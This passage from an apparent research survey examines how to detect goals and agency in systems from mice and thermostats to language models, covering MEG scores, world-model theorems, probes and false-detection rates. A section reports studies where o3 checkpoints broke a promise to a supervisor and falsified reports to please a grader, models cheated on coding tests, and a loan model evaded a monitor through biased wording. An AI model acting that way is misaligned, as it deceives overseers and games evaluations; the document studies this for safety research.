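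They avoid the problem by choosing targets that exclude the system's actions, such as its later position. This works only if the target isn't equivalent to the action. On a floor without ice, the mouse always ends up where it chose to go, so a clockwork mouse that always turns right counts as maximally directed at being on the right.

Even with a sensible target, a goal may fit only the situations that someone has observed. Imagine a mouse that always runs right, in a laboratory where the cheese is on the right 99% of the time. It heads for the cheese on 99% of runs, so its score for getting the cheese is

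0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 + ln 2 = 0.64

out of a possible 0.69. If the experimenter starts placing the cheese on each side equally often, the same mouse with the same habit scores 0. Its score for being on the right is 0.69 throughout.

Training can produce such policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when situations that distinguish two goals are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still come close to the highest possible reward. A researcher who measures MEG in that training environment will find the policy strongly directed at the intended goal, and will discover the mistake only when conditions change. The score can also shift without any real change in the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

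### The thermostat and the rock

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* doesn't score a thermostat or the rock in the pipe. The scores below are worked here from its formula.

For the thermostat, suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm. Switching the heater on raises the temperature, and switching it off lets the temperature fall. The utility is 1 if the temperature moves towards the set level and 0 if it moves away. A working thermostat always makes the right choice, and no other policy does as well, so it scores ln 2, the maximum.

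The mouse that always runs to visible cheese gets the same score as the thermostat. Both systems observe one of two states, choose one of two actions, and succeed if the action matches the state. Their arrows and probabilities are identical, so any measure that uses only these must score them equally. The adaptation test separates them, because a mouse that learns would adapt if the floor carried it to the opposite side, but the thermostat would not adapt if its heater were rewired so that "on" cooled the room and "off" warmed it.

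Recalculating MEG after the rewiring still gives ln 2, so the score doesn't reveal the thermostat's failure. The thermostat now makes the worst choice every time, and the only worst policy scores as high as the only best one. The same value now counts as evidence that the thermostat is avoiding the set temperature.

We can treat the rock's size as a choice between small and large, where only a small rock blocks the pipe. The rock is small and the water stops, so its score for blocking water is ln 2. A more detailed description makes the problem worse by raising the score. With 100 possible sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the score is ln 100, or about 4.6, well above the most the mouse can score with two directions to choose from.

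A single rock has no policy, and its score is high only because someone noticed a rock that fits. A partial remedy is to include all the rocks that might have rolled into the pipe. If their sizes are spread evenly over the 100 possibilities, the score is 0. But this requires knowing which other rocks to count, whereas widening the pipe requires only the one rock. For a unique system, such as a newly trained network, there may be no obvious population to compare it with.

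### Measuring under interventions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* names this weakness as the main drawback of MEG and suggests calculating the score under interventions. Unlike a goal that fitted by luck, a true goal should still predict behaviour after someone changes the environment. The paper leaves this extension to future work.

A simple version is easy to work out for the five recurring cases. Put each system in two environments equally often, give it time to adapt if it can, and score it over both with a single utility and a single β. The environments are:

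- cheese mostly on the right or mostly on the left, for a mouse that learns
- a narrow or a wide pipe, for the rock
- a normal or a rewired heater, for the thermostat
- a cold or a hot climate, for natural selection acting on fur
- a reward on the right or on the left, for a robot that learned to turn right before its developers froze its policy

| Case | MEG in the usual environment | MEG over both environments | Adaptation test |
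|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that learns | 0.69 | 0.69 | Agent |
| Rock with two possible sizes | 0.69 | 0 | Not an agent |
| Finished thermostat | 0.69 | 0 | Not an agent |
| Natural selection | 0.64 | 0.64 | Agent |
| Frozen policy | 0.69 | 0 | Not an agent |

In the usual environment, MEG hardly distinguishes the five systems. Over both environments, its results match those of the adaptation test in every case. The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy each make the right choice in only one of the two environments, which is no better than chance. Natural selection scores slightly lower than the mouse because a few animals always have the wrong fur.

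The agreement depends on how one does the calculation. With a separate β for each environment, the thermostat would score 0.69 in both, since it would count as seeking the set temperature in one and avoiding it in the other. The agreement also depends on the proportion of trials in each environment. If only 1% of the trials use the rewired heater, the thermostat scores 0.64, so an experimenter has to decide how much weight to give to circumstances that may never occur.

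The two tests would still disagree about some systems. The clockwork mouse wired to a dial follows the cheese as reliably as a real mouse does, so it also scores 0.69 over those two environments. The coin toss that exposes the toy in the terminal-edge test doesn't help here, because every system has a MEG score of 0 when its choices have no effect. Interventional MEG would expose the toy only if the experimenter thought to vary the ice as well. With p at 0.75 or 0.25 and q at 0.9 or 0.1, the toy makes the better choice in only two of the four combinations, and its score falls to 0.

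Nobody appears to have published MEG scores under interventions. The closest work is Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation of countries that vote on pollution. They fitted their model of countries as agents to 1,000 changes in the citizens' preferences and tested it on 500 others, so a utility that merely fitted the first set would have done badly on the second. Their definition of an agent is also close to the adaptation test. An agent has to respond rationally to its utility in every context, and it is non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two contexts. By that standard, the rewired thermostat is not an agent that seeks the set temperature. Their results don't give any country a MEG score, though, because they compared their model with a forecast of no change rather than with random choice.

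## Evidence from inside trained systems and from changed beliefs

The wind-up toy that reached the balloon by luck has only pegs inside. A trained neural network is harder to interpret because it contains millions or billions of numbers. Researchers have searched inside such networks for a model of the world, states that behave like beliefs, and rules that change with experience. Another approach is to change what a system believes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

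### Must a competent agent contain a world model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The changes are interventions that fix, shift or otherwise transform the value of a variable, and random mixtures of such interventions.

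The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision switches. Take a mouse on a dry floor, where it always ends up on the side it chooses. The cheese is on the right with probability q, which the mouse has learned and the experimenter wants to find out. The experimenter lets the mouse know that from now on they will move the cheese to the left with probability r, and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − r)q, and the mouse should switch to the left once this falls below 0.5. If it switches at r = 4/9, then

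(1 − 4/9) × q = 0.5

and q is 0.9. With enough questions of this kind, the experimenter can reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent is good but not perfect, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall while the shortfall is small.

The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows the utility and that the decision does not affect the utility through the environment. So it covers a program that labels images, but not the mouse on the ice, whose choice changes its position. It also allows for exceptions in finely balanced environments.

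We can conclude that the agent already held the model only if we also know how it adapts. A mouse that learned each new arrangement by trial and error would also switch at r = 4/9, but it would learn the value of (1 − r)q afresh each time and would not need to know q.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover decisions that do change the environment. They ask for competence at many goals instead of adaptation to many changes. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them and get from any one to any other, and the probabilities stay fixed. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal with up to n successive steps. Anyone with access to its policy can then estimate the probability p of any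 transition with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the ice, where p is 0.75, an agent with δ = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.065 if n is 101 and at most 0.0065 if n is 10,001.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals and see which it attempts. Suppose a mouse that follows instructions is told to slip either at most k times or more than k times in its next 100 runs, and its first move shows which goal it is aiming for. If it slips on a quarter of runs, it should aim for "more than k" when k is 24 or less and "at most k" when k is 25 or more. The value of k at which it switches therefore shows how slippery the floor is.

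Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partial observability, stochasticity, and less general agents.

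However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step, its policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities. Such short-sighted agents therefore need no world model, so a system without one may still have a goal.

The presence of a world model does not show that a system has a goal either. Both theorems assume that the goal is known and derive the model, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They mention proposals to avoid building agents by building passive oracles, which are essentially world models. Since anything broadly competent must contain a world model, we should expect to find one in a capable language model whether it has goals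 of its own or only carries out other people's.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define when an observer can consistently treat a system's internal states as beliefs. The observer must supply a model of how a hidden feature of the world produces the system's inputs, and a map from each internal state to probabilities for that feature. The interpretation is consistent if, for every input the model allows, updating the old state's probabilities by Bayes' rule gives the new state's probabilities.

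One of their examples is a counter that adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. An observer can interpret it as working out whether someone is tossing a coin that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. A count of d then means odds of 3^d to 1 in favour of the 75% coin, since each head should multiply the odds by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and adding 1 to d does that. Another observer could suppose that the coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and read the same count as odds of 9^d to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the counter favours either. There need not even be a coin, because the beliefs have to fit the system's own workings but can be quite wrong about the world.

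Natural selection is a counter of the same kind. In the earlier example, the ratio of thick-furred to thin-furred animals rises by a factor of 1.1 in each cold generation and falls by the same factor in each hot one. An observer can read this ratio as the odds that the species lives where 52.4% of generations are cold rather than 47.6%, because each cold generation would multiply those odds by 0.524/0.476, or 1.1. This interpretation is consistent, but few people would say that the species has beliefs about the climate.

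Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation and collects rewards over time. A system counts as an agent for a given POMDP if its states can be interpreted as correctly updated beliefs and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the system never receives them.

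Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo ignore how a system came about, and they require only that its actions be optimal according to its own model of the world. The frozen robot fails the adaptation test, but by their criteria it can count as an agent that turns right because it still believes the reward is there.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely such interpretations apply. An observer picks a set of acceptable situations. If the system and its surroundings can stay within that set forever, the observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings and acting on them.

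A thermostat shows how the beliefs arise. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C, switches it off at 21 °C, and leaves it unchanged at 20 °C. Once the room is in this range, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 degrees and off only at 20 or 21. The observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If an electrician rewires the heater to cool the room, the interpretation stays consistent, because the observer can say that the thermostat still believes that the heater warms the room.

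The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is open and will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. Interpreting the rock in the pipe this way is trivial for the same reason. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. The thermostat falls somewhere in between, but they have no measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

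They also say plainly that the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the way in which the system is supposed to achieve it. This makes the approach a poor detector of goals, since it checks a goal that someone has already proposed, and many things pass. It is better at ruling interpretations out, because a system whose states do not change as the proposed beliefs should cannot have those beliefs. (*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) leaves internal states aside and interprets only outward behaviour.)

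### Classes of information processing

A different way to reduce false positives is to require a certain kind of mechanism. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems have no memory and turn inputs directly into outputs.
- **Class II** systems have internal states that carry information from the past, but process it by a fixed rule.
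- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own earlier activity.

On this view, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Kagan and colleagues think that definitions based on behaviour fail to distinguish mimicry from agency, and that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent. They suggest that Class II includes a form of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

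The line between Class I and Class II is not entirely clear. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. They say that someone who knows how a Class I system works can recover its input from its output, apart from noise. Knowing that a heater is on isn't enough to recover the room's temperature, so on/off thermostats seem to fit better in Class II. The inconsistency doesn't affect agent detection, since both classes are below the threshold.

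The line between Class II and Class III matters more, and it depends on what counts as the rule. The trial-and-error controller is in Class III if its heating command counts as its rule, and in Class II if the command is only a memory. The frozen network that finds the better lever could be in either class for the same reason. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But placing a system in Class II or Class III of their hierarchy seems to require choosing a frame.

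Applied to the recurring cases, the two approaches give these results:

| Case | Beliefs that an observer can read into it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in the pipe | One belief that never changes | I at most |
| Thermostat | The room is in the lower or the upper part of its range | I or II |
| Mouse that learns | Depends on how its brain works | II or III |
| Natural selection | Odds on how often the climate is cold | II or III |
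| Frozen robot | The reward is on the right | I or II |

### Probing a language-model agent

Researchers can also look for particular beliefs inside a trained network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. Each combination of size and wall density had ten grids, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

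Every move the model made on open floors was on a shortest route, but only 66.6% were in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions or layouts.

Keys did affect the model, even when it didn't need them. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Someone who saw only that maze might conclude the model wanted keys. The researchers suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

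They then trained probes, which are small networks that predict some fact from another network's internal activity. Using activity recorded just before the model began to reason in text, a probe identified the contents of each square with about 70% accuracy. On 11 × 11 grids, this probe reached 76%, compared with 39% for a simpler, linear probe. The decoded maps were imprecise, with several squares near the true goal marked as the goal. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps dropped from 75% to 60%. Another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% before the reasoning to 66% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

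The decoded maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor map and not from the lack of a goal. However, some wrong moves would also be right on a map with random errors. If the researchers are correct, a purely behavioural measure would have understated how directed the model was at its goal.

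But if the decoded map were what the model believed, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid, and mostly they don't:

| Grid | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

The real grid also fitted the moves better than the blurred maps did at every wall density but one. The researchers attribute this to reducing each map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. Some of that improvement is automatic, because with more candidate goals, more moves count as heading for one.

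Interventions gave a further reason for caution. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this at all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. A probe can find information that the network contains but does not use at that point.

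The study also does not establish where the goal comes from. The researchers stated it in the prompt, and the probes show that the model encodes the goal square's approximate location. A model that only had to describe the grid would also need to encode that location.

### Changing beliefs about what earns reward

The adaptation test changes the consequences of a system's actions. With a language model, researchers can instead change what the model believes about those consequences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether a model is trying to please the automated grader that scores its answers during reinforcement learning or to do what its developers intend. Both aims lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

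Their method separates the two in three steps:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
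3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

If G is the grader, D the other party and f some feature of the answers, the measure is

rate of f when G wants f and D does not − rate of f when D wants f and G does not

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they use the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate, so that features which are already very common or very rare can still register a change.)

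The documents have to describe conflicting preferences, because when early trials described only one party's preferences, the models assumed that others shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must approve of it. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models may recognise a test and choose what they think the tester wants.

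Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please, using trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. On three other sets of tasks, it made the user-pleasing model look slightly more inclined to please the grader. That would be a false positive for reward-seeking if the model had really learned to please users, but the researchers suspect it had not. They point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well of the three.

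They then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
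|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise about as often after reading that the leadership insisted on honesty as it did before reading any documents. After reading that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost never broke its promise. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader's style preferences also grew during training, while its choices between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. These models also followed the grader's preferences more than the original models did. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage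 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

In a mechanised causal graph, these results would support an arrow from the grader's scoring rule to the model's policy. They do not show that the arrow is terminal, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. One could separate the two cases by adding documents saying that scores no longer affect training, then checking whether the model still does what the grader scores highly.

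Several other explanations are possible:

- **Better memory.** The late copy may simply have absorbed or recalled the documents better. But then its choices between users and leadership should have shifted as well, and they hardly did. Højmark and colleagues checked this and other confounding factors and found none that adequately explained the change. A narrower version is harder to exclude, in which long exposure to graders makes documents about graders especially memorable.
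- **Side effects of the extra training.** The conclusions are about the original model, but the experiments were on altered copies. The researchers did not compare the two broadly on unrelated tasks.
- **Uneven documents.** The documents about one party may have been more convincing than those about another. This could distort a single measurement, but is less likely to explain a change between copies that read the same documents.
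- **A learned reflex.** The model may have picked up a habit of following whatever it associates with scoring, without expecting anything from it. The method measures only how behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader.

The trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. A result of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

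### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares claims that AI systems scheme with early research on whether apes could learn language. The grid-world study summarises the paper as arguing that the evidence for deliberate scheming is limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or an account of the mechanism.

Højmark and colleagues print several striking transcripts in which o3 reasons openly about its grader, but these are anecdotes, and they label them as cherry-picked. Their main results are less anecdotal because they predicted that the late copy would respond more to the grader, gave matched copies opposite beliefs as a control, and counted outcomes over hundreds of runs.

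They do not supply a mechanism, but other work has begun to. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for training environments that are easier and harder to cheat. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers showed that intervening on the representation changes behaviour.

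Probes for deceptive intent are harder to check than the grid-world probes. The grid-world researchers knew where the goal was, but checking a deception probe requires already knowing which answers the model meant to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to check whether a detector of strategic deception works.

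Smith and colleagues also use animals to explain the difficulty. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before, or because it understands what its owner will think. One could try to tell which by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

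Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to hide what it was doing, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording without any purpose. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say that further investigation would be needed to find out. They recommend putting a model in closely related situations, changing what it believes in each, and measuring how its actions change. Even then, it may be unclear whether a model asked to play a deceptive character is trying to deceive or only playing the part.

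## What makes a detection false, and how often a scan would err

Whether a model playing a liar is really trying to deceive depends on what counts as trying, and every claim that a detector has made a mistake runs into the same difficulty. To call a detection false, one needs a standard of truth that is separate from the detector. At least three are in use:

- **Prediction.** A system has a goal if supposing so predicts its behaviour best. This is close to Dennett's view.
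- **Representation.** A system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and guides its actions.
- **Frame.** A system has a goal only relative to a frame, which includes a choice of boundary and variables, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* maintains.

Suppose a scan reports that all five of the recurring cases are agents. The table shows which of these reports would be errors. (The last column applies the adaptation test once someone has chosen a frame.)

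| Reported as an agent | Prediction | Representation | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that learns | Correct | Depends on its brain | Correct if it learns between trials |
| Rock in the pipe | Error | Error | Error, unless the frame includes a plumber who chose it |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Depends on whether its setting counts as a representation | Error without its designers, correct with them |
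| Natural selection | Correct for fur, but not for every trait | Error | Correct if the mix of fur counts as a policy |
| Frozen policy | Correct until the reward moves | Depends on what it learned | Error without its training, correct with it |

Only the rock comes close to being an error by all three standards.

The prediction standard allows several answers to be true at once. If a mouse always finds its cheese on the right, neither "it wants cheese" nor "it wants to be on the right" is a false positive until someone moves the cheese. The representation standard is stricter, but it may fail to count some real mice as goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mouse brains encode progress through a task, and infers that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

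### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

By any of these standards, naming the wrong goal is also an error. Behaviour alone is poor evidence of which goal is right. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which actions are best. An experimenter can remove more of the ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies an ambiguity that remains even then, because real agents make mistakes and an observer doesn't know which actions are mistakes.

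They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, at least three pairs fit perfectly:

- The mouse wants cheese and always chooses the best action.
- The mouse wants to avoid cheese and always chooses the worst action.
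- The mouse wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.

Any reward is compatible with any policy π because, as in the last pair, one can always define a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward. A program that describes a pair needs only a few more instructions to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair with the indifferent planner is almost as simple as the policy, because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic account of a person has to be longer, since it also contains information about which of the person's actions are mistakes.

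The reversed pair is no easier to exclude. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the opposite goal fits the same behaviour at the cost of two minus signs. (These results hold for "reasonable" programming languages. One could design a language in which the right answer happens to be the shortest.)

The argument already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more observation would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what the agent wants or how it plans. People make such assumptions constantly, and they often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests they share many of them.

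The terminal-edge test avoids part of the problem, because all three accounts of the mouse give a terminal edge from the cheese to the policy. In each, the policy changes when the cheese moves, and stops changing once the mouse's choices have no effect. But the edge does not show whether the mouse is seeking cheese or failing to avoid it. Kenton and colleagues exclude the perverse account by assuming that agents always choose the best policy, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say no observation can supply.

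Even correctly identifying an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because the agent may have false beliefs about that environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides the agent, and derives bounds on what an observer of its past behaviour can predict in a new environment.

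### The case that goals are in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its examples of missing cheese and black holes do little damage to MEG, but it also has stronger arguments:

- **Goals have no natural grain.** A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese now, or just an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin. One can always add another condition to a goal, and a detector needs some way to tell the two versions apart.
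- **Other agents complicate the model.** Imagine two mice competing for cheese that both can smell. If one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.
- **Different mechanisms can serve the same goal.** Two systems may both seek cheese but have nothing in common inside, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other.
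- **Goals depend partly on the outside world.** A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow. An astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not the astronaut knows it.

The paper concludes that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not any underlying property of the system.

The best reply is that a question can have many versions and still have a definite answer in each. An experimenter can replace the cheese with cream cheese, or make the mouse wait a day to eat it, and see whether its policy changes. If no possible experiment could distinguish two goals, someone who wants to predict what the mouse will do doesn't need to choose between them. The observer also doesn't decide how well a model fits a system. The length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but two surveyors with the same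 ruler should get the same answer. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the variables and the utility should get the same MEG score.

Even with this reply, people still have to decide which differences between versions of a goal matter, because there are endless versions and time to test only a few. The paper also says the measures may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings, so the disagreement is smaller than its title suggests. It favors observing how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. But it suggests looking for features such as persistence, and someone would have to decide what counts as persistence.

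The paper's one experiment is weaker than its arguments. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But the probe may have failed for a simpler reason. One can usually rearrange the units inside a network without changing what it does, so the same solution can appear as many different lists of weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the grid-world study of a language model, probed activity instead of weights and found the approximate location of the goal.

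### How often a scan would be right

Even if researchers agree on a frame and adopt the adaptation test as their standard, a scan for decisions can go wrong. Kenton and colleagues' proofs assume that the exact probabilities under every intervention are known, but a real experimenter has to estimate them from limited data.

Algorithm 1 adds terminal labels in one round of experiments (the labelling round). In another (the checking round), it removes a label if the response continues even when that response has no effect. An experiment too weak to detect a response adds no label in the labelling round, but in the checking round it leaves the existing label in place, so a weak checking round produces false agents.

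Suppose a scan tests 100 candidate pairs of mechanisms. Five involve real decisions, and the other 95 involve mechanisms that only react, like the integrating controller, which keeps responding after its command has stopped having any effect. Each round has a power of 0.8, so it detects 80% of the responses that exist. The checking round has a false alarm rate of 0.05, so it wrongly detects a response in 5% of cases where there is none.

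| | Real decisions | Reactive mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5 | 95 |
| Get a label | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | 95 × 0.8 = 76 |
| Keep it after the check | 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 | 76 × 0.2 = 15.2 |

The scan reports 19 decisions on average, of which 3.8 are real, so one detection in five is right. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for a real scan, but they show that when real agents are rare, most detections can be false even if the test's error rates are reasonably low.

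The share of detections that are right is

(5 × 0.95) / (5 × 0.95 + 95 × (1 − power of the checking round))

The power of the labelling round cancels out. A better labelling round finds more of the real decisions, but it also labels more of the reactive mechanisms, so each detection is no more trustworthy than before. The power of the checking round and the rarity of real decisions make much more difference:

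| Real decisions in 100 | Power of the checking round | True detections | False detections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 38 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 15.2 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 38 | 8 | 83% |

The example is pessimistic in one way, because many real mechanisms, like the rock, respond to nothing. Such a mechanism gets a label only through a false alarm in the labelling round. If all 95 were inert, and that round also had a false alarm rate of 0.05, the scan would wrongly identify about 4.5 of them as agents. Even then, fewer than half of the detections would be correct.

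### Correcting for many tests

When researchers run many tests, they usually demand stronger evidence from each one. The simplest correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so that 0.05 becomes 0.0005 for 100 tests. This works well in the labelling round, where it would reduce the number of false agents among inert mechanisms from 4.5 to about 0.05.

The same correction in the checking round leads to more false detections, because the test misses more of the responses that should remove a label. For a standard test with normally distributed errors, power falls from 0.8 at the ordinary threshold to about 0.25 at the strict one. If we apply the correction only to the checking round of the original example, about 57 reactive mechanisms keep their labels along with four real decisions, so only one detection in 15 is right.

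A better rule for the checking round removes the label unless the experiment shows that any remaining response is too small to matter. If this rule wrongly passes 1% of the reactive mechanisms and correctly passes 80% of the real decisions, the scan reports 3.2 real agents and about 0.8 false ones, so four in five detections are right.

Repeating the check also helps. If the algorithm removes a label whenever any of three independent checks finds a response, the share of correct detections rises from 20% to 85%. This only works if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If a mechanism takes a month to respond and the experimenter always waits a week, every check will miss the response.

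Too many checks can cause the opposite error. Algorithm 1 tries a range of settings for each arrow and removes the label if there is a response in any of them. With 16 independent settings and a false alarm rate of 0.05 in each, a real decision keeps its label only 44% of the time. The error rates in the example are for a whole round, so an experimenter would have to choose the threshold for each setting to meet them.

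### Hidden causes and clumsy interventions

Larger samples do not correct an experiment that measures the wrong thing, which can happen when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose that heaters tend to break down in winter, when people also turn up their thermostats. Someone who relies on maintenance records will find that thermostat settings go up when heaters fail, and may conclude that the settings respond to the heaters. If the same person then does the checking round in a single week in the laboratory, the response disappears because the season doesn't change, and the setting is still falsely labelled a decision. A hidden cause that operates only during the checking round can instead remove the label from a real decision.

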